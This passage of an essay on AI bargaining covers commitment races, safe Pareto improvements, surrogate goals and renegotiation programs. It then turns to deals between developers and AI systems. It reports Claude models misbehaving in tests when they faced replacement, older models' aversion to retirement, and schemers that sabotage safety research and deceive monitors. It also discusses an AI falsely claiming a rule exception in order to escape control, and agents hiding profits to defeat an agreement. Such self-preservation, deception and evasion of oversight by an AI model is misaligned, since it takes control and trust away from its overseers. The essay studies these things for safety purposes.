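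For this reason, a model published in June 2026 by DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, doesn't assume that agents reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments. It describes two phases. In the later one, each agent already has a program that determines its demands and what it will do if talks fail, and each knows the other's program. The agents either arrive at compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones and carry out their fallback policies. In the earlier phase, they decide which programs to use. At any moment an agent can do one of three things:

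- commit to some restriction on its program, and try to show the other agent that it has done so
- open or close a channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments
- prepare, for instance by thinking longer or building better tools for making commitments

An agent can make a partial commitment that rules out some conduct early and settle the details once it knows more, rather than choose a complete program at once. For example, it could hand its remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, or publish a rule of impartiality in a document that outsiders can audit.

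The race shows why this could be valuable. Suppose both sides could commit to 90 units, and Ana binds herself in advance never to demand more than 60. In the mixed equilibrium, each side now commits half the time, and the chance of conflict falls from 64 to 25 per cent. Her limit raises her own average payoff from 18 to 30 and Ben's from 18 to 45. If Ben then accepts the same limit, each side's average payoff returns to 48.

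An agent might close a channel because it isn't ready to commit. Say Ana wants to adopt a program that splits evenly with anyone who will do the same, but needs another week before she can prove that it binds her. In the meantime, Ben could lock in a demand for 90. He gains from this only if she learns of it while she can still adapt to it. If she visibly stops listening until her own program is in place, she removes his reason to do it. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky, because Ben might close his channel too. Neither would then see what the other was locking in, which is how the race to commit leads to incompatible demands.

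The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that agents have no private information, and that only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no part. It also leaves out decisions by the agents' developers. DiGiovanni acknowledges that none of these assumptions is trivial. For now, the model is more useful for listing the choices agents face than for predicting what they will do.

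### Withdrawing if the other side has also committed

Conditional commitments might seem to solve the problem. Ana could commit to demanding 60 and to withdrawing that demand if she finds that Ben has made an incompatible commitment. If Ben does the same, both withdraw their demands and split evenly.

The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why this may not work. If Ben expects Ana to withdraw, he may make a high demand and stick to it. Against her clause, a firm demand for 60 gets him 60, while a clause of his own gets him 50. If both are firm, they get nothing, and if only one is firm, the other gets 40. These are the payoffs of the original race, with "firm" in place of "commit" and "withdraw" in place of "wait". Ana and Ben still have to choose between committing and giving way, and in the mixed equilibrium conflict occurs 4 per cent of the time.

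The clause is worse for Ana if demands have no limit. If Ben can verify the clause before he commits, he can lock in 99, and she will withdraw and take 1. A cooling-off period, during which either side may cancel its commitment, has a similar flaw, since each side would want the other to cancel.

Ana could make her clause stricter, so that she gives up her demand for 60 and splits evenly only if Ben's program contains the same clause. A firm demand would now get Ben nothing, so he does best to copy her clause. But this works only if they have the same idea of an even split. If Ana's clause gives her 67 units under one standard of fairness and Ben's gives him 50 under another, the clauses don't match and neither Ana nor Ben gives up their demand.

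### Changing the conflict and leaving the demands alone

Another approach is to accept that demands may clash and make the clash less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. A *safe* Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off regardless of how the agents would have bargained without it, so the parties don't have to agree on what would have happened or what division would be fair.

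Their example involves two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission, which decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country without an army is at the mercy of one that has one, so raising an army is better whatever the other side does. Both commissions will therefore raise one, which leaves these payoffs:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
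|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, clashing demands wouldn't lead to war, and each country would get 1 instead of −3. The other payoffs would stay the same. Each parliament can therefore instruct its commission not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3, provided the other parliament gives the same instructions.

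The commissions now face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, the result is now a harmless clash worth 1 to each country, and every other result is unchanged. In the equilibrium where each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in 16, so the scheme raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities to see that the scheme can't leave either country worse off.

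The argument depends on two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that the presence of such options doesn't affect their other choices. The second is that they play any two games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if one can be turned into the other by renaming the options, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number, and adding a constant to them.

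The instruction to treat a harmless clash as a war matters because making conflict less destructive can otherwise leave both sides worse off. In the race between Ana and Ben, suppose each now gets 20 units from conflict instead of 0. If they keep committing one time in five, each expects 48.8 units instead of 48. But if they know that conflict is less destructive, committing is less risky. In the new mixed equilibrium, each commits one time in three, conflict occurs 11 per cent of the time, and each expects only 46.7 units. They benefit from the change only if their agents keep bargaining as if conflict still gave each of them 0.

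### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob could make his AI agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the adverts. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

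Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the adverts would do $1,000 of damage, and his agent refuses one threat in five. Each threat then costs him an average of $440 without a surrogate goal and $240 with one. If the rival gains $300 when Bob leaves, it makes an average of $220 per threat in both cases.

The rival is therefore indifferent between the two threats and might still choose the adverts. Bob could give it a reason to switch by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of real harm. But a rival who didn't know about the surrogate goal would then face an agent that refuses more often, and might carry out more real threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a gentler method of choosing a surrogate threat that costs the rival slightly less to carry out.

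The agent has to respond to both threats in the same way. If it gives in less often when the threat is only to burn money, the rival will go back to threatening adverts. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could do this, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate one. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly, but two other methods worked much better. One trained the model further on examples in which it responded to surrogate threats as it had to the ordinary ones. The other used three separate requests, in which the model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version.

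In the last step of the three-step method, the model has no information that the original threat was harmless, so this can't influence its answer. The method also had the fewest side effects. One possible side effect is that a model that tries to prevent money from being burned might start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while further training changed them by about 9.

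These experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and let them only give in or refuse. In real disputes the right response may be unclear. A business facing hostile adverts might run adverts of its own, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is no obvious equivalent response when the threat is to burn money. The rival must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, so all the difficulties of predicting a trained model apply here too. The three-step method might make this easier, since the rival could inspect the code that makes the three requests, but the rival would still have to know how well the model translates.

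### Renegotiation programs

Agents that can read each other's programs have another option. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate. Each program contains a default, the program its owner would otherwise have submitted, and follows it if the other program doesn't renegotiate. If both renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would do against each other. When the result would be wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they adopt that outcome if their proposals match.

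The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence and the other demands 80 per cent. If they fail to agree, both will try to seize control, and one will also set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and both still try to seize control, but neither sets off the device. This is a modest improvement, but the AIs can adopt the programs without settling who deserves what.

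Matching proposals is itself a bargaining problem, because there may be many improvements and each side will prefer different ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program announce a set of results it would accept. The programs then choose from the results in both sets. A program can also make its set depend on the other program, so it can be flexible with a stubborn partner without giving up a better deal with a more generous one.

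In the meeting example, each person gets 1 from the third slot, the same as from the other person's favourite. The first person's assistant can therefore add the third slot to its set without weakening its position, because the second person has no reason to reject the first person's favourite in the hope of getting the third slot. The same is true for the second person's assistant, so both assistants can add the third slot, and the two people meet then.

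In general, the method guarantees each side at least what it would get from the efficient deal it likes least. A deal is efficient if no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other. In the meeting example, the guarantee is 1. When Ana and Ben divide 100 units, the efficient deal each likes least gives the other everything, so the guarantee is zero, which doesn't help if conflict simply means no deal. But if conflict were a war that left each of them 50 units worse off than having nothing, the method would prevent that loss. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the case of two nuclear powers that would both rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. Under the right conditions, the method would prevent annihilation, although a less destructive conflict might still happen.

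These conditions determine whether each agent would choose such a program for itself:

- The agents commit independently, and neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.
- Everyone knows that all the commitments are credible.
- Each agent knows what every result is worth to the others, or can use programs that disclose this conditionally.
- No agent expects the other to bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate.

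Macé and colleagues consider the last condition mild, because the other side gains nothing from such a punishment. The agents don't have to predict each other correctly, so the result holds even if both are overconfident about winning. Independence may be harder to achieve. Two copies of the same model could well expect to make the same choice, and an agent that commits after seeing the other's program isn't committing independently.

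### Schemes that outsiders can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs both require one side to look inside the other's agent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes schemes that need only a check on what the parties did. The parties first agree what each combination of choices in a "token game" will oblige them to do in reality. They then play the token game by writing their choices on paper and revealing them at the same time, so anyone can see afterwards whether they kept to the agreement.

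In their example, two countries dispute part of a newly ice-free sea passage. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or making a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If both send their navies, they go to war and each loses 10. Each country could also claim the whole passage, including the other's waters, but neither would do this alone because of the international outrage. If both agreed to do so, with one sending its navy and the other making an announcement, the first would get 8 and the second −1, a higher total than they would reach otherwise.

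The countries can use a lottery over these unusual results to improve every outcome worth less than 5 to them. A country that would have got v now gets 0.6v + 2 on average, so 5 stays 5, 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2 and −10 becomes −4. (The paper's table gives −5.5 for the last, which doesn't fit its formula.) Because the same formula applies to every result, the token game has the same structure as the original dispute. Even if each country is confident of getting 5, neither loses by agreeing to the token game.

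No such scheme exists for the race between Ana and Ben. All its peaceful outcomes already divide the full 100 units, so neither side's payoff can rise without reducing the other's. Ana's payoffs of 60 and 40 must therefore stay the same. To preserve the structure of the game, the new payoffs must lie on a straight line when plotted against the old ones, and a line that leaves 40 and 60 unchanged also leaves the conflict payoff of 0 unchanged.

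Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found a way round this by having an outsider take on the risk of a clash. Ana and Ben play the race on paper. If both write "commit", they divide the goods peacefully instead of fighting, so nothing is wasted, and hand over all 100 units to someone who bought the right to them beforehand. After any other result, the buyer gets nothing. A buyer who expects a clash 4 per cent of the time will pay up to 4 units, which Ana and Ben share. If the buyer pays the full 4, each has an extra 2 units whatever happens, so their incentives are the same as before, and each expects 50 units instead of 48.

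The scheme needs safeguards. Ana and Ben mustn't commit to their token choices before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash look likely. The buyer mustn't be able to influence the game. The price has to stay secret until the game is over, because Ana could infer from a high price that the buyer expects Ben to commit. The buyer would presumably also want assurance that Ana and Ben won't make a private deal after the sale to avoid a clash.

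Payments between the two sides can also help when one peaceful result is worth more in total than the others. Suppose Ana gets 6 and Ben gets 1 if she wins a game of Chicken, while Ben gets 5 and Ana gets 1 if he wins. If Ben wins the token game, they can still let Ana win the game of Chicken and have her pay him 4. Ben then still gets 5, and Ana gets 2 instead of 1.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments made a safe improvement possible considerably more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. Real disputes differ from random games, so these results compare the methods with each other but don't show how often they would help in practice. Payments also made it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because they can shift gains from one player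 to the other.

### Who would agree to such a scheme, and when

That disagreement is a problem for all these methods. If Ana will accept only the improvement that favours her and Ben only the one that favours him, they may end up in the conflict that either improvement would have avoided. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a guarantee that limits the damage, but they also show that, under their assumptions, no method of this kind can give a stronger one.

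A safe improvement may also encourage people to demand more. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured drivers take less care. Ana's agent may bargain as if conflict were worth 0, but Ana chooses its demand knowing that conflict is really worth 20. If she and Ben both raise their demands from 60 to 70 units, each agent commits 40 per cent of the time and conflict occurs 16 per cent of the time. Each side then averages 45.2, which is less than the 48 they expected without the scheme.

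Each side will therefore want evidence that the other hasn't raised its demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda considers two standards for this. The weaker one requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. The stricter one also requires that the demand not depend on whether the agent *expected* the other side to take part. An agent that demands 70 from everyone could meet the first standard, but it would fail the second if it chose 70 because it expected most of its partners to join. The second is much harder to check because it concerns the agent's reasons for choosing a number. The agenda leaves open which standard agents would insist on.

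If they insist on the stricter one, the order of decisions matters. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands has a stake in the surrogate threats, so it has reason to be careful. If it sets its demands first, it can treat those threats as harmless and ask for more. It may then be safest to adopt the scheme early and set demands later. But a race pushes agents to lock in demands early, and a firm demand with no provision for renegotiation may rule out a scheme permanently.

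Well-meant rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The agenda describes a case in which developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal even when this would prevent further harm. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to ask. The exception would need very careful wording, because an AI that wanted to escape control would have a reason to claim that it applied.

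The theory also has a gap, because a safe improvement leaves everyone at least as well off as under their original strategies, but an agent may still prefer some other option. Aliceland may prefer the scheme to leaving its commission free, but would most like to bind the commission to demand the desert with an army, whatever Bobbesia does. If Bobbesia sees this commitment in time, it will give way. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this gap by allowing any program as the default, including one that always insists, but their proof requires both sides to commit independently. Nobody has yet established when an agent would still accept such a scheme if one side can move first.

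Safe improvements don't end the race to commit first, because they are meant to preserve each side's bargaining power. A side that commits alone still gets 60 units, and the other side gets 40. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs would be likely, though not overwhelmingly likely, to use such schemes without outside help, and has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them. It therefore plans to test whether a model endorses commitments that would needlessly rule out a safe improvement later.

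## Bargains between machines and people

Most of the negotiators discussed so far have been machine agents that could, at least in principle, inspect each other. A company bargaining with its own AI system can copy the system, test the copies, retrain them and erase their memories. But the system has no comparable way to examine the company, whose staff and policies may change before a promise is due.

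The company's power also makes its promises hard to believe. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out that developers have in some way selected everything a model has ever seen, and that researchers often place models in invented situations. A model therefore can't easily tell whether an offer is real, or whether it comes from the company or from a customer pretending to be the company, and the model has no legal protection against fraud.

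### Paying an AI system to cooperate

*Making deals with early schemers*, which Julian Stastny and two co-authors wrote in 2025 for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes paying AI systems that secretly work against their developers. It concerns systems with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such a system has few good alternatives to a deal, because a more capable one will soon replace it and may have quite different goals.

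The system would promise to stop sabotaging safety research, report any security flaws it knows about, and demonstrate how it could have deceived its monitors. In return, the developers would donate money to a foundation, whose trustees would spend it as the system wished, provided the spending did no harm.

The system couldn't sue if nobody paid it, so Stastny and colleagues want the law to require the trustees to represent the system's interests. They expect this to be difficult, so they would also look for trustees who care about the job.

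The trustees would keep most of the money in escrow until people had better tools for understanding models. Investigators could then examine the stored weights and records to check whether the system had kept its promises. This would give the system a reason to want people to stay in control, but the system would have to trust them for a long time. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests concentrating instead on deals that the parties can complete and verify soon.

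Stastny and colleagues identify humans' lack of credibility as the main obstacle. Suppose a system would lose 10 units by admitting its real goals, because its developers would then retrain it. If it is sure that an offer is real, any offer worth more than 10 is enough. But if researchers make nine fake offers for every real one and the system can't tell them apart, the offer has to be worth more than 100, since the system loses just as much by admitting its goals in a test. Developers can make up for some doubt by offering more, but the system may suspect a trick if the offer is implausibly generous.

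Even negotiating is risky for the system, because it may reveal its goals and then forget the conversation, while the company remembers. The company could promise not to exploit what it learns, but the system would have to trust that promise too. The trustees and investigators would also eventually have to reward a system that had admitted to working against people, even though it could not punish them for refusing.

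### Rules about lying to models

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden looks for ways to make real offers recognisable. A company would publicly promise to:

- avoid staging fake versions of deals it may one day want to offer in earnest, such as payment for admitting misaligned goals
- reserve a special string of text for honest statements, and filter it out of customers' messages
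- compensate models that harm their own interests by helping people, especially if someone deceived them

The company could still give models false information about how to build weapons, or test them with fake opportunities to seize power, because these situations don't resemble a negotiation. But Finnveden objects to an experiment in the *Sleeper Agents* paper, where researchers put a model in a situation much like a real deal and didn't follow through when the model confessed. Ryan Greenblatt later offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main promises, although the original prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models.

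A secret cryptographic key would be harder to imitate than a string of text, but Finnveden knows of no scheme that a language model could check without an outside tool. Protecting that tool from tampering may be no easier than filtering the string.

Forethought has turned these ideas into a draft company policy. Only authorised administrators could use the special text, the company would log every use, and a compliance officer would publish a quarterly report. The company would also include internal records about the policy in its training data, and promise not to remove evidence of violations. A model might find this persuasive because so much material would be hard to fake. But a company that can train a model to recognise an honesty policy might also be able to train it to believe in a policy the company doesn't follow.

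Compensation is only a broad intention in the draft, and Forethought hasn't yet worked out how a company could change the policy, although the process for changing it matters at least as much as its current wording. Honesty also limits testing, because if a model must withstand every possible input, its developers have to test it on false promises too, including ones that contain the special string. Finnveden accepts that developers must choose between running such tests and being able to make the model credible promises.

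### Giving AI systems legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. They start from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which people and AI systems can each attack the other or leave it alone (the AI systems' payoff comes first):

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
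| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is the best response whether or not the other side attacks. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because nobody would be left to sue after a serious breach.

A right not to be switched off might help, but only within narrow limits. People would then exploit AI systems instead of destroying them, and the two sides would in effect divide the 5,000 units that people get from a one-sided attack. AI systems would submit only if they received more than 1,000, and people would prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone only if people kept more than 3,000. No division would satisfy both sides if the total were 4,000 or less. People would also gain by withdrawing the right later, so AI systems would have little reason to rely on it.

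Trade is different because both sides gain from it. If it added more than 2,000 units to what each side gets from peace, attacking a peaceful partner for 5,000 would no longer be worthwhile. Courts would enforce each small deal, and the prospect of more deals would discourage war. Mutual attack would remain an equilibrium, however, because a side that was attacked would still get 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by staying peaceful. The game would now be a Stag Hunt, so for peace to hold, each side would have to believe that the other would choose it. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights could help people signal that they will choose peace.

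But people could repeal these rights if trade stopped being profitable. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights would do little good once people had nothing worth selling. They expect trade to last longer than many others expect, because even an AI system that was better than people at everything would have limited computing power. It might pay people to do some work to free that power for something more valuable. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves freely, since large numbers of cooperating copies might no longer have enough reason to keep the peace.

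Legal rights could also make AI systems' own promises more credible, because a system that owned property could lose it in court.

### Promises that an AI system can read

People could write some of their promises as programs, which an AI system could inspect even though it can't inspect the people. Suppose a company restricts a system's internet access, requires human approval for everything it does, and promises that these restrictions are temporary. The staff who made the promise may leave, and their successors may not want to take responsibility for lifting the restrictions.

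The company could publish a program that contains exact conditions. For example, it might promise to drop the approval requirement once the system had completed 10,000 tasks and outside auditors had found no serious violations. If the auditors' records met these conditions and the company did nothing for 30 days, the program would publish a notice. The system could read every line before it agreed to cooperate, but the promise would still depend on people:

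| Part of the promise | What the system can check | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for lifting restrictions | The text of the program | The company has to use this version |
| Evidence that the system has met them | The auditors' signatures | The auditors have to be honest and see all the relevant records |
| Public notice | The code that publishes it | Someone has to keep the program running, and the public has to care |
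| End of the restrictions | Whether it can now act without approval | The company has to change the controls |

The company could let the program operate the controls directly, so that no employee had to lift the restrictions. But then a system that behaved well only until it was free would be freed on schedule, even if people had found new evidence against it. The company would want an exception for such evidence, and whoever applied the exception could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely. Requiring them to publish their reasons and renew the exception each month would make this harder.

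Signed records could help a system judge other things the company tells it. Each piece of information would carry signatures showing which instrument recorded it, which software processed it and who handled it. The system would again need a trustworthy tool to check the signatures, and information with a genuine signature could still be false. The company could also publish rules for creating and instructing copies of a model, which would give each copy some evidence about how the company treats the others.

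People can break any of these promises if enough of them agree to, so it matters how many must agree. A promise that one employee can cancel is worth much less than one that only the company, its auditors and a court can break together.

### What companies have promised so far

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives safety as one reason, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences about future models, but it did "not commit to taking action on the basis of such preferences".

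Anthropic later refined the promise in a document describing the character it wants Claude to have. The company made an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, and added that it would try to have them preserved even if it ceased to exist.

The 2025 announcement names no outside body to enforce the promise or check that the weights still exist, so the promise depends mainly on the company's reputation. A published hash of each model wouldn't show that the weights still exist, but an auditor could check by occasionally asking the old models new questions.

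The promise still stood in late November 2026, when Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed six models the company had retired since February. Customers can't use retired models, so Anthropic has promised to preserve a file, not a working service.

In one case Anthropic did more than it had promised. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept the model available to paying users. The model had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a blog, with staff reviewing each essay before posting it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models.

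*Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* praises the original promise for going further than anything at other AI companies. *Model weight preservation* calls it a good precedent but doubts that it does much for the models directly. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Whatever the cause, a company that trains its bargaining partner can change what the partner wants, and therefore how much the company must offer.

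### AI agents as guarantors of human agreements

Companies and governments might also use AI agents to make their promises to one another more reliable. An agent could keep carrying out an agreement after the people who made it retire or lose an election. But an agent that serves only its owner could make agreements less reliable.

Suppose two AI companies agree to share their future profits equally if both follow the same safety rules, so that neither has to rush. One of them is about to earn 1,000 units and would owe the other 500. Its agent, whose goal is to enrich the shareholders, creates a second agent that earns 800 of those units separately and sends them directly to the shareholders. The company now appears to have earned only 200, and pays 100. Its agent might also corrupt the courts to defeat any claim. If the other company foresees this, it may refuse the deal, and both will keep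 racing.

To prevent this, the companies could require all their capable agents to obey the law and treat the agreement as binding on themselves. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would examine the agents and how the companies had trained them. In a dispute, neither company could use an AI system unless the other had equal access to it, and any unclear term would be interpreted in favour of tighter restrictions on the agents. The inspector would still find it hard to predict what a trained model will do.

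Treaties raise the same problem, because a government can act only through others, who may come to include AI agents. If those agents would break a treaty whenever doing so helped their government, other governments have little reason to sign it. The agents would have to keep to the treaty even if their own government ordered them not to. Obeying national law wouldn't be enough, since the government could change that law.

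In Fearon's example of shifting power, such an agent could keep paying the declining state 70 units a year even after the rising state had become stronger. This would work only if the rising state could neither seize the revenue nor replace the agent. A government that wants to be able to shut down its AI systems would be reluctant to give one that much independence.
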